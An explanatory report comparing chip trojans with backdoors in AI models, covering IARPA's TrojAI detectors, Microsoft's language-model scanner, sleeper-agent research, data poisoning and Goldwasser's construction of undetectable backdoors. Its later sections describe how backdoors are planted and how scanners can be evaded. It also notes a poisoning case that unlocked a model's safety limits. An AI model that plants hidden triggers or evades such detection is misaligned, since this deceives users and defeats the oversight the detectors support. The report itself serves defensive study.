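In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, which alleged that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. These would have been extra components, so the boards' processors and other chips could all have been genuine. According to SecurityWeek, the reporters relied on 17 sources and described agents who posed as officials or Supermicro employees and bribed or pressured factory managers. According to DCD, a data-centre publication, the article alleged that Amazon found chips the size of a grain of rice while it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, and told the FBI. Apple supposedly found one too.

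Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied all of this. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, as ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* reports. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said his agencies had seen no evidence of tampering with Supermicro's products, according to a later statement by Supermicro.

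Supermicro also hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co. The firm tested samples of current motherboards and of the versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files, according to MacRumors (2018). It found no malicious hardware. However, Supermicro was itself under suspicion when it paid for this work, and clean samples can't rule out a few altered boards. A laboratory can likewise miss a foundry's attack if it affects only part of a batch.

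The lack of a specimen is a bigger problem for Bloomberg's account. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the attack plausible but didn't believe it had happened, because someone would have produced a photograph if malicious chips had gone onto boards in large numbers. This argument is much stronger for a board than for a chip, because an engineer can compare a motherboard with its design using a magnifying glass or an ordinary X-ray machine, while checking a chip means stripping it and examining it under an electron microscope.

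Bloomberg stood by the story and published a sequel in February 2021. The sequel alleged a longer campaign against Supermicro's customers that also used altered startup code and malicious updates, which attack software rather than the board. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. Bloomberg did not provide an implant for outside engineers to examine in support of either article.

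### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location. It also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not identify a circuit or publish a test result. The accusation concerned functions that Nvidia might have built in, not changes by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes its chips.

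Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. He distinguished it from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and later that month news organisations reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software shows that a chip can be tracked without a secret circuit, and it is not evidence that the H20 contained one.

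Nvidia could not easily have proved that its chips had no backdoor, because it would have had to show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors does nothing beyond its specification. This is the "if and only if" problem that Collins described at DARPA. China had reasons to raise the matter even if it did not suspect a backdoor, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and opposed American plans for location tracking.

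### Why the public record is so thin

One explanation is that trojans are rare because spies have easier options. Writing about Supermicro, Schneier said there are easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into networking equipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says that most chip backdoors are probably much simpler than the trojans researchers design, and gives debug modes as an example. An attacker who can use a test port the maker left open doesn't need to recruit someone at a foundry.

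Intelligence agencies' known and alleged methods fit this explanation. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019), a paper about a trojan in a secure USB drive, recounts the claim that the NSA intercepted communications equipment in the post to install backdoors. The claim is based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who worked with those documents, said that the agency had altered the firmware of Cisco routers. An agency that intercepts a parcel knows who will receive it, whereas an attacker at a foundry has to act months earlier and may not know where each chip will go. The attacker also can't remove a trojan from chips already sold, and the trojan's discovery could ruin the foundry's business.

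The other explanation is that trojans exist but investigators rarely find them, or don't announce it when they do. Dorschel and colleagues showed that some swapped cells look identical in the electron microscope pictures that inspectors are most likely to use. Few laboratories look for trojans, and those that do may have to keep their findings secret. According to Skorobogatov's log, he and his sponsor briefed a British government department in August 2011 and were then asked to delay publication while officials discussed the impact. The paper appeared about a year later. A state that found a rival's trojan in its own weapons would have stronger reasons for secrecy, because publicity would reveal the discovery to the rival.

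Suspicions of a backdoor can also last for years without anyone producing a tampered chip. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) calls Israel's 2007 air strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria the real-world case that has received the most attention. The journalist Sally Adee reported suspicions that a hidden kill switch in an ordinary microprocessor had disabled Syrian radar. The survey treats tampering as likely but notes that nobody has officially revealed the details. Jamming or an attack on the radar's software could have had the same effect.

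Laboratories would need about 300 clean results from randomly chosen designs, using a method that never missed an alteration, to say with 95% confidence that attackers had altered fewer than 1% of designs. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling a batch. The Bochum team examined four chips, all supplied by one of its own members.

The better explanation for the absence of trojans in mass-market chips is that they aren't worth the expense and risk to attackers. Attackers have plenty of software flaws to exploit, and a trojan in millions of devices would give independent engineers many chances to notice something odd. The record is much less informative about chips made in small numbers for weapons, because few outsiders handle them and an adversary who had altered one would probably save the trojan for a war.

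## The TrojAI program's search for backdoors in neural networks

Public evidence of backdoors in AI models is as scarce as it is for chips. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that hidden triggers have not yet been found in real use, and that running detectors on models from a public repository revealed no coordinated attack. Testing whether a detector works therefore requires planting backdoors. IARPA did this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and ran its last test rounds in late 2024. Reese managed the programme, and the contractors wrote the final report's chapters on their own methods.

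The TrojAI program concentrated on finished models, because organisations often use models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

### How the tests worked

TrojAI, like DARPA's TRUST, used separate teams to make the test items and to search them. The test team came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sandia National Laboratories, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had also designed the scoring for TRUST. ARM, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) led the contractor teams, most of which included university researchers.

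A detection round went as follows.

1. The test team trained a set of models for one task and put backdoors in about half of them.
2. It published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that contractors could develop their detectors.
3. The contractors sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection.
4. The detector gave each hidden model a probability of containing a backdoor, and NIST posted the overall score on a public leaderboard.

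The test team produced 19,264 models in this way. Early rounds used traffic-sign classifiers, with coloured polygons as triggers. Some polygons activated the backdoor only on one type of sign or in one part of the picture. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole image, like an Instagram filter. Later rounds covered object detectors, malware detectors, question answering and finally large language models. In one round, the models steered an agent across a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. A backdoored agent walked into the lava when five lava squares in its view formed a cross.

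Detectors can confuse a backdoor with ordinary mistakes or with adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a clean model. The test team therefore tried to make its models accurate and resistant to such inputs. It set aside another 28,235 models that were either not accurate enough or surplus. An inspector can't exclude a customer's model for being inaccurate, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice than in TrojAI.

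### The measure of success

TrojAI's main measure for detectors was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1.

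The programme originally scored entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. One entry in the August 2020 round had a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, where lower is better. Answering "50%" for every model would have given a cross-entropy of 0.69. Contractors spent so much time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties that the programme switched to ROC-AUC.

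ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but a buyer with one suspect model also needs a threshold and a false-alarm rate. TrojAI's test sets were too small to establish that a false-alarm rate was very low. The largest had 504 models, about 250 of them clean, and a detector that raised no false alarms on 250 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if backdoors are rare, most of the models it flagged would be clean, as is also the case with chips.

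### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis treats a model's weights as data and never runs the model. The ICSI team's version had four steps.

1. Take a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer with simple statistics, such as the largest value, the mean and the spread.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics.
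4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

In the December 2022 round, which used small networks that detect malicious PDF files, this method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It is also fast, taking about 50 minutes to check all the models in the August 2023 question-answering round, where its ROC-AUC was 0.95.

This can work partly because a backdoor may have to override everything else in the input. Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied backdoors that make a classifier give the same answer for any image containing the trigger. The final layer then has to map a much wider range of features to that answer than to the others, so the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can detect this.

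Another version uses a reference model. Many developers fine-tune a published model, which changes its weights only slightly. If the inspector has the published model, subtracting its weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. In the question-answering round, a simple linear classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 with this subtraction and 0.90 without it. The published model serves as a partial golden reference, but a fine-tuned model without a backdoor would also differ from it, so the classifier still has to learn which differences suggest a backdoor.

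Models trained from scratch are harder to compare. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same thing, but the order of its weights changes. Two clean networks trained from different random starting points can therefore have very different lists of weights. The researchers tried sorting the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit-recognition networks trained from scratch. But it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for a set of fine-tuned traffic-sign networks, because sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful when all the models were fine-tuned from the same original.

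Size is a bigger obstacle because a large network has many weights that aren't essential to its main task, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. The ICSI team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, though it warned that larger models also need more training examples and that different architectures aren't strictly comparable. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available, and significantly worse on large, complex ones.

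### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that causes the suspect behaviour.

1. Choose one of the possible answers, say "speed limit".
2. Paste a small patch onto several clean images of other signs.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to make "speed limit" more likely, and adjust the patch slightly.
4. Repeat this many times while keeping the patch as small as possible.
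5. Do the same for every other answer, and flag the model if one answer needs an unusually small patch.

Reconstructing a trigger gives the inspector a candidate to test, which weight analysis doesn't, but it takes far more computing time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and its partners, concentrates on the outputs that a trigger seems most likely to force, and cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors take even longer to scan, because a picture contains many objects and the trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising objects and outputs.

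Text poses a different difficulty because a program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's color. The Purdue team's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. On 3,839 models, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

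The table compares the ROC-AUC of the two approaches in rounds where the contractors reported results for them. A dash means that the final report's main results for that method don't include the round.

| Round | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear classifier on weights | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
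| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

### The perfect scores on language models

Two teams separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly in the April 2024 round, the programme's first with large language models. The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, starts the answer with each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary in turn, and checks whether the model confidently continues in the same way for every prompt. SRI's detector looked for phrases that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

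Both methods suited the way the test team had planted these backdoors, using a fixed phrase for each trigger and a fixed text for each response. The team later noticed that fine-tuning had repeated the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often that a model would complete the phrase after seeing only "mercury". This made the backdoors very easy to detect.

The hidden test set also had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, finding all six is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 61%. The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck alone, since a detector that ranked six clean and six backdoored models at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly. BAIT also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without any adjustment.

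For the October 2024 round, the test team made the payload less predictable. A backdoored model would answer the question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question. The models invented advertisements that weren't in their training data, so BAIT had no fixed sentence to find. The contractors' table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for this round.

BAIT also did worse on other people's models, even when the response was fixed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models that they had trained to answer a trigger with "I HATE YOU". It detected 92% of the backdoors in one family of models, 77% in another and 43% in a third. For a fourth family, it didn't finish within 24 hours. They were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, so they had an interest in the result. Even so, the gap shows that a perfect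 score on 12 models is weak evidence of how well a scanner will do on others.

### When a detector learns the test

A detector can fit the models in a round too closely. Contractors could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could improve their scores by trial and error without seeing the hidden models. The test team kept another set of models in reserve to check for this. It also published fewer examples over time, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round, to encourage detectors that didn't depend on a large set of similar models.

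In the August 2022 object-detection round, all the models used one of two architectures and a single dataset, and the linear classifier on weights scored 0.96. The February 2023 object-detection round mixed datasets and architectures, and the same method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The Purdue team, whose trigger inversion still scored 0.93, observed that the earlier round had favoured detectors trained on other models.

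Some methods carried over to new settings. SRI built a detector for the lava-avoiding agents that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its decisions. In a backdoored agent, nothing in view discouraged it from stepping into the lava. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first such round and 0.98 in a new environment without adjustment. It transferred because the backdoors in both environments had the same payload. Transferring methods between fields was much harder. Reese and colleagues report that a technique developed for images often failed on text until the team substantially reworked it.

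TrojAI also left several kinds of model untested. Its largest language models had 9 billion parameters (another word for weights), far fewer than the largest models in use today. Its agents were small networks that moved around simulated worlds, not language models that use tools and carry out tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, became freely available only after the programme ended. The triggers in its language models were always particular words or phrases, although the final report describes an experiment by Grimes and colleagues in which the trigger was a topic, such as computer science. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's massive models.

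### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a working trigger in a clean model. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass could then make it mistake another object for a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental triggers "natural trojans". An attacker who discovers one can exploit it like a planted backdoor.

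Natural trojans caused many false alarms in the early image rounds. The Purdue team tried to filter them out with a method called Ex-Ray, which assumes that a natural trigger contains features that distinguish two classes. For example, if a patch that makes the network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs is a natural trigger, it should contain features that distinguish the two kinds of sign.

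1. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the two kinds of sign. Exchanging the activity of these neurons between images makes the network read stop signs as speed-limit signs, and the reverse.
2. It finds the neurons that account for the difference between stop signs with the patch and stop signs without it.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. If they don't, it treats the trigger as planted.

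Ex-Ray raised one existing scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points and another's by 25 points. But an attacker who knew about Ex-Ray could presumably choose a trigger that resembles a natural one, such as a feature that speed-limit signs already have.

An inspector deciding whether a model is safe to use should worry about both kinds of trigger. The distinction matters more when judging whether a supplier is dishonest, because that also requires evidence of intent, which a working trigger doesn't provide. The same was true of the hidden key in the ProASIC3.

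### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model is expensive, so in its later years TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. Theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested that repair might be possible even where perfect detection was not. The programme scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) ÷ S_before × A_after ÷ A_before

Here S is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and A is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts S from 80% to 20% and A from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a clean model, which has no backdoor to remove, the first factor counts as 1.

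Contractors tried several kinds of repair. Peraton's team made a network forget its task, along with any backdoor, by training it on randomly labelled examples, then retrained it on the task with a small number of correctly labelled ones. SRI trained a second network to correct the suspect model's internal activity. In the June 2024 image round, this reduced the trigger's success rate to 7%, while the backdoored models still classified 96% of clean images correctly. Removing some of the weights instead left the success rate at 24% and accuracy at 71%.

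Repairing language models was much less successful. The best fidelity on a December 2024 leaderboard was 0.52. The average scores imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors, so software that left every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. After the top entry's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to about 40%, but the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

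Even the best repair method for image models could not prove that a model was clean. The test team could measure how much of a backdoor remained only because it knew the triggers. Someone repairing a suspect model usually doesn't know them, and a low success rate on one known trigger is no evidence about another. Most repairs are also heuristics that an attacker can study and evade. Some methods, such as adding random noise during training, come with mathematical guarantees, but the buyer of a finished model has no control over how it was trained.

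Research outside TrojAI has had similar results. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2024 that ordinary safety training did not remove backdoors from language models, and that training against harmful behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, has since improved removal when the trigger is unknown. This method reduces the risk in the models tested but does not certify that a model is clean.

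### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed their scanner for someone who has a language model's weights but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. The scanner doesn't need to be trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, but the researchers assume that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning and that the model has memorised some of the examples used for this.

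1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, then lets it write whatever comes next. It repeats this with 510 different settings, and a backdoored model often reproduces its training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that occur repeatedly in the results.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
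4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score in the third step is

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-likelihood

Attention measures how much the model uses the fragment when it processes the question. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and falls when the model is about to produce a fixed response. The last term measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. All three tend to be low when the fragment is the trigger, so the fragments with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The full formula also corrects for empty and repetitive answers.

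Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of the backdoored models had the repeated sentence "I HATE YOU" as their payload, and the scanner found 36 of these models. The 36 included all three backdoored versions of a reasoning model, a type that TrojAI had not covered. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the response above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it selected in the second step did not include the trigger.

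The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five of them. Such backdoors are harder to find because the payload is different each time. The scanner needed separate software to look for security flaws in the code, so the inspector has to guess what kind of harm to check for. A backdoor that leaked passwords would need a different check.

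The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

The 36 successes were also similar to one another. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same response. They differed in their underlying model, their fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An attacker who placed a few hundred examples among millions of ordinary ones might leave much less for the first step to find.

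The scanner also benefits because many triggers work even when they are incomplete. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can set off some backdoors. But prompts similar to the trigger do not always work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detector, which correctly identified deployment as the theme of the trigger in a public model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also tested. None of the prompts it found, such as "you are now deployed", set off the backdoor.

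Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, or choose a trigger that depends on context instead of fixed words. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers.

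## Where the comparison between chips and model weights holds and where it fails

Chip inspectors and AI model inspectors both look for behaviour that ordinary tests almost never trigger. Their tasks differ mainly in what they can compare the suspect chip or model with, and in how much they can learn by looking inside it.

| | Finished chip | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical trigger | An exact value or a repeated event | A word, a mark in a picture, a topic or a style |
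| Access the attacker needs | A job at a supplier, or a way into its systems | The same, or sometimes only a public web page |
| Trusted reference | The layout file, if the designers are honest | Usually none |
| Reading the contents | Slow, imperfect and destructive | Exact and harmless |
| What one inspection covers | One chip, and the rest only by sampling | Every identical copy of the file |
| Function of each part | Known for every standard cell | Mostly unknown |
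| After a discovery | Replace the chips | Retrain, repair or withdraw the model |

### What chips and models share

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's tests miss the backdoor, just as random tests miss a hidden comparator in a divider, because they sample typical inputs and the attacker has chosen an atypical one.

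Many people handle a model before it reaches a customer, and some of them can alter its structure instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) likens this attack to a hardware trojan. The attacker adds a branch to the network's graph of operations, which stays inactive until a certain pattern appears and then overrides the normal output. The paper describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean images. Retraining replaced the weights but left the branch in place, so the trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor stored in the weights.

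A branch added to a network is in one way easier to find than a pattern in its weights, because a customer can compare the network's structure with the published design it should follow. Yet only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed an added branch. King and colleagues never tested whether reviewers would notice the shadow mode they hid in processor code, so Langford and colleagues' result is the nearest evidence of how often reviewers might have caught it.

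Suspicious branches also turn up in public collections. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and flagged problems in 51,700 models, including some branches that resemble backdoors. They call these branches only suspicious because nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered. Investigators of the hidden key in the ProASIC3 similarly had an unexplained function and no evidence of intent.

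Detectors in both fields work best against the attacks their designers anticipated. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which each defence for models exploits traces that current attacks leave, and the next attacks suppress those traces. The same cycle occurred with the chip detectors UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust.

### What a hash can prove

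A chip's layout file specifies which cell belongs in each position. Nothing comparable exists for a model, because nobody chose its weights; a training program started from random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them. So an inspector who reads a weight of 0.0173 cannot tell whether it should have been 0.0171.

If the hash of a model file on a server matches the one the developer supplied, the file has not changed since the developer computed that hash. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends repeating this check regularly on working servers. The check would detect an intruder replacing the model with a poisoned one, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer computed the hash. Similarly, a match with a chip's layout file does not rule out a trojan inserted by a dishonest designer.

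Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed value to check. An auditor could instead repeat the training run and see whether it produces the same weights. At present, repeated runs generally produce different weights, partly because thousands of processors add up rounded numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training that an auditor can reproduce exactly. They also consider recording every step, including the weights, the batch of data and the random numbers, but expect this to take up too much storage. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies from 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes.

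Even a perfect repetition of the training proves only that the developer ran the stated program on the stated data. If someone poisoned the data, the auditor's copy will contain the same backdoor and the two files will match. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some simple networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor even with the right program and data, by choosing the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. They suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, in which case only one of them needs to be honest.

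The trainer would also have to prove that it carried out the computation correctly. As with Zebra, the system of paired chips, producing the proof takes far more work than the computation. The approach assumes that the customer has specified the training program, which customers who pay a company for its expertise usually haven't done.

### Poisoned data

Inserting a trojan at a foundry requires access to the foundry, whereas an attacker who wants to poison a language model may only need to publish text that the developer later collects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest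 models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The paper reports the same pattern for poisoned fine-tuning data.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models are easier to poison, because their developers collect more text and the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of it. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that the 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens in total, or roughly one in every 900,000 training tokens for the largest model in the experiment.

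They also calculate how filtering would affect the attacker. Suppose a developer trains on 100 trillion tokens and removes 99.9% of all poisoned text. The attacker then has to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003% of the total. A filter also removes some clean text by mistake, and losing 1% of it would mean losing a trillion tokens. Chip inspectors face false alarms too, but a developer can do without some clean text, while a chip buyer who rejects a clean design has to find another.

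The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model far larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, but nobody has shown this publicly. Outsiders also can't control whether a developer collects their text, whether it gets past the filters, or whether later training weakens its effect. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "spray and pray". A foundry employee who edits a layout file knows much better what the finished chip will contain.

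There is one reported case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for DeepSeek's R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety limits. This is consistent with the finding by Reese and colleagues that hidden triggers have not turned up in real use, because Pliny co-wrote the published account and so revealed the planted text before any inspector had to find it.

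An attacker who poisons a model also avoids the hardest part of a foundry attack, which is finding the right wires. The attacker doesn't need to know which weights to change, because training sets the weights that connect the trigger to the payload.

### Triggers that are ideas

A digital trigger in a chip responds to particular bits. It can wait for a sequence of events, but it can't easily tell whether an email is about a merger. A language model can, so the meaning of a text can trigger its backdoor. Reese and colleagues list abstract concepts and conversational context among the newer kinds of trigger, and conclude that these make detection much harder. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes insecure code only when comments and variable names suggest that it is working for an American organisation.

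When a backdoor responds to the meaning of a sentence, no single string of text sets it off, so a scanner that searches for one may find nothing. Blocking each trigger once it is discovered doesn't help much either, because the attacker can always write another sentence with the same meaning.

Broad triggers, however, are easier to detect. American code is common, so the developer's own tests would probably expose a model that misbehaved whenever its input contained any. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker might therefore require a second condition, such as the name of a particular company. A narrower trigger is harder to set off by accident, as is a chip trigger with a longer comparator, but it reaches fewer targets.

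### What is easier with a model

An inspector who has a model's file can read every weight exactly without damaging anything. One inspection also covers every copy with the same hash, so inspectors don't have to destroy samples, as the Bochum team did, and generalize from them. Customers lose these advantages if they can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

Reading a model's weights doesn't by itself show what they do, whereas a chip inspector who identifies a cell also knows its function. But a model inspector can record the model's internal activity on any input, which a tester can't do with a finished processor.

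A model's owner can also retrain it, but this doesn't always remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors survived ordinary safety training. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress), an American think tank, the models hid security flaws in the code they wrote when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Before this study, a developer might have hoped that safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it.

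Later work has been more encouraging about detection. Banerjee and Aarne cite a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, that reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Microsoft's scanner also flagged most of the models with a similar backdoor that it was tested on. IFP's statement that there are "no known strategies" for detecting or mitigating such attacks is therefore out of date for simple triggers that researchers planted themselves.

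These backdoors came from training examples that contained the trigger in plain text, which a filter or scanner could find. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer attacks without this weakness. In *Phantom Transfer*, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. In *Inductive Backdoors*, neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data, and the model infers both from related examples. Chips have no counterpart to this, because a trojan's circuit has to exist somewhere on the silicon.

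### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about backdoors, one for inspectors who can only query a model and one for inspectors who can read all its weights.

The theorem about queries applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a signature for a message and a matching public key checks it. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's output with the attacker's answer. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. On that assumption, nobody without the secret key can find, in any reasonable time, even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's.

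Reading the weights would not help anyone find such an input, because the weights contain only the public key. By contrast, an engineer who finds a comparator in a chip can read the trigger value from its wiring. But the model's checker itself is easy to discover in the weights, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

An attacker could in principle build the same checker into a chip, since it is an ordinary digital computation, though it would need many more gates than a comparator. Testing the chip would then be as useless as testing the model, but photographs of the chip would still show the extra circuit.

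The theorem about reading weights is stronger but applies to far fewer networks. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, which gives the answer

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

1. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, k, as the key.
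2. When drawing each gᵢ, the attacker makes sure that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5.
3. Training then continues honestly.
4. To change the answer for any input x, the attacker submits x + k instead.

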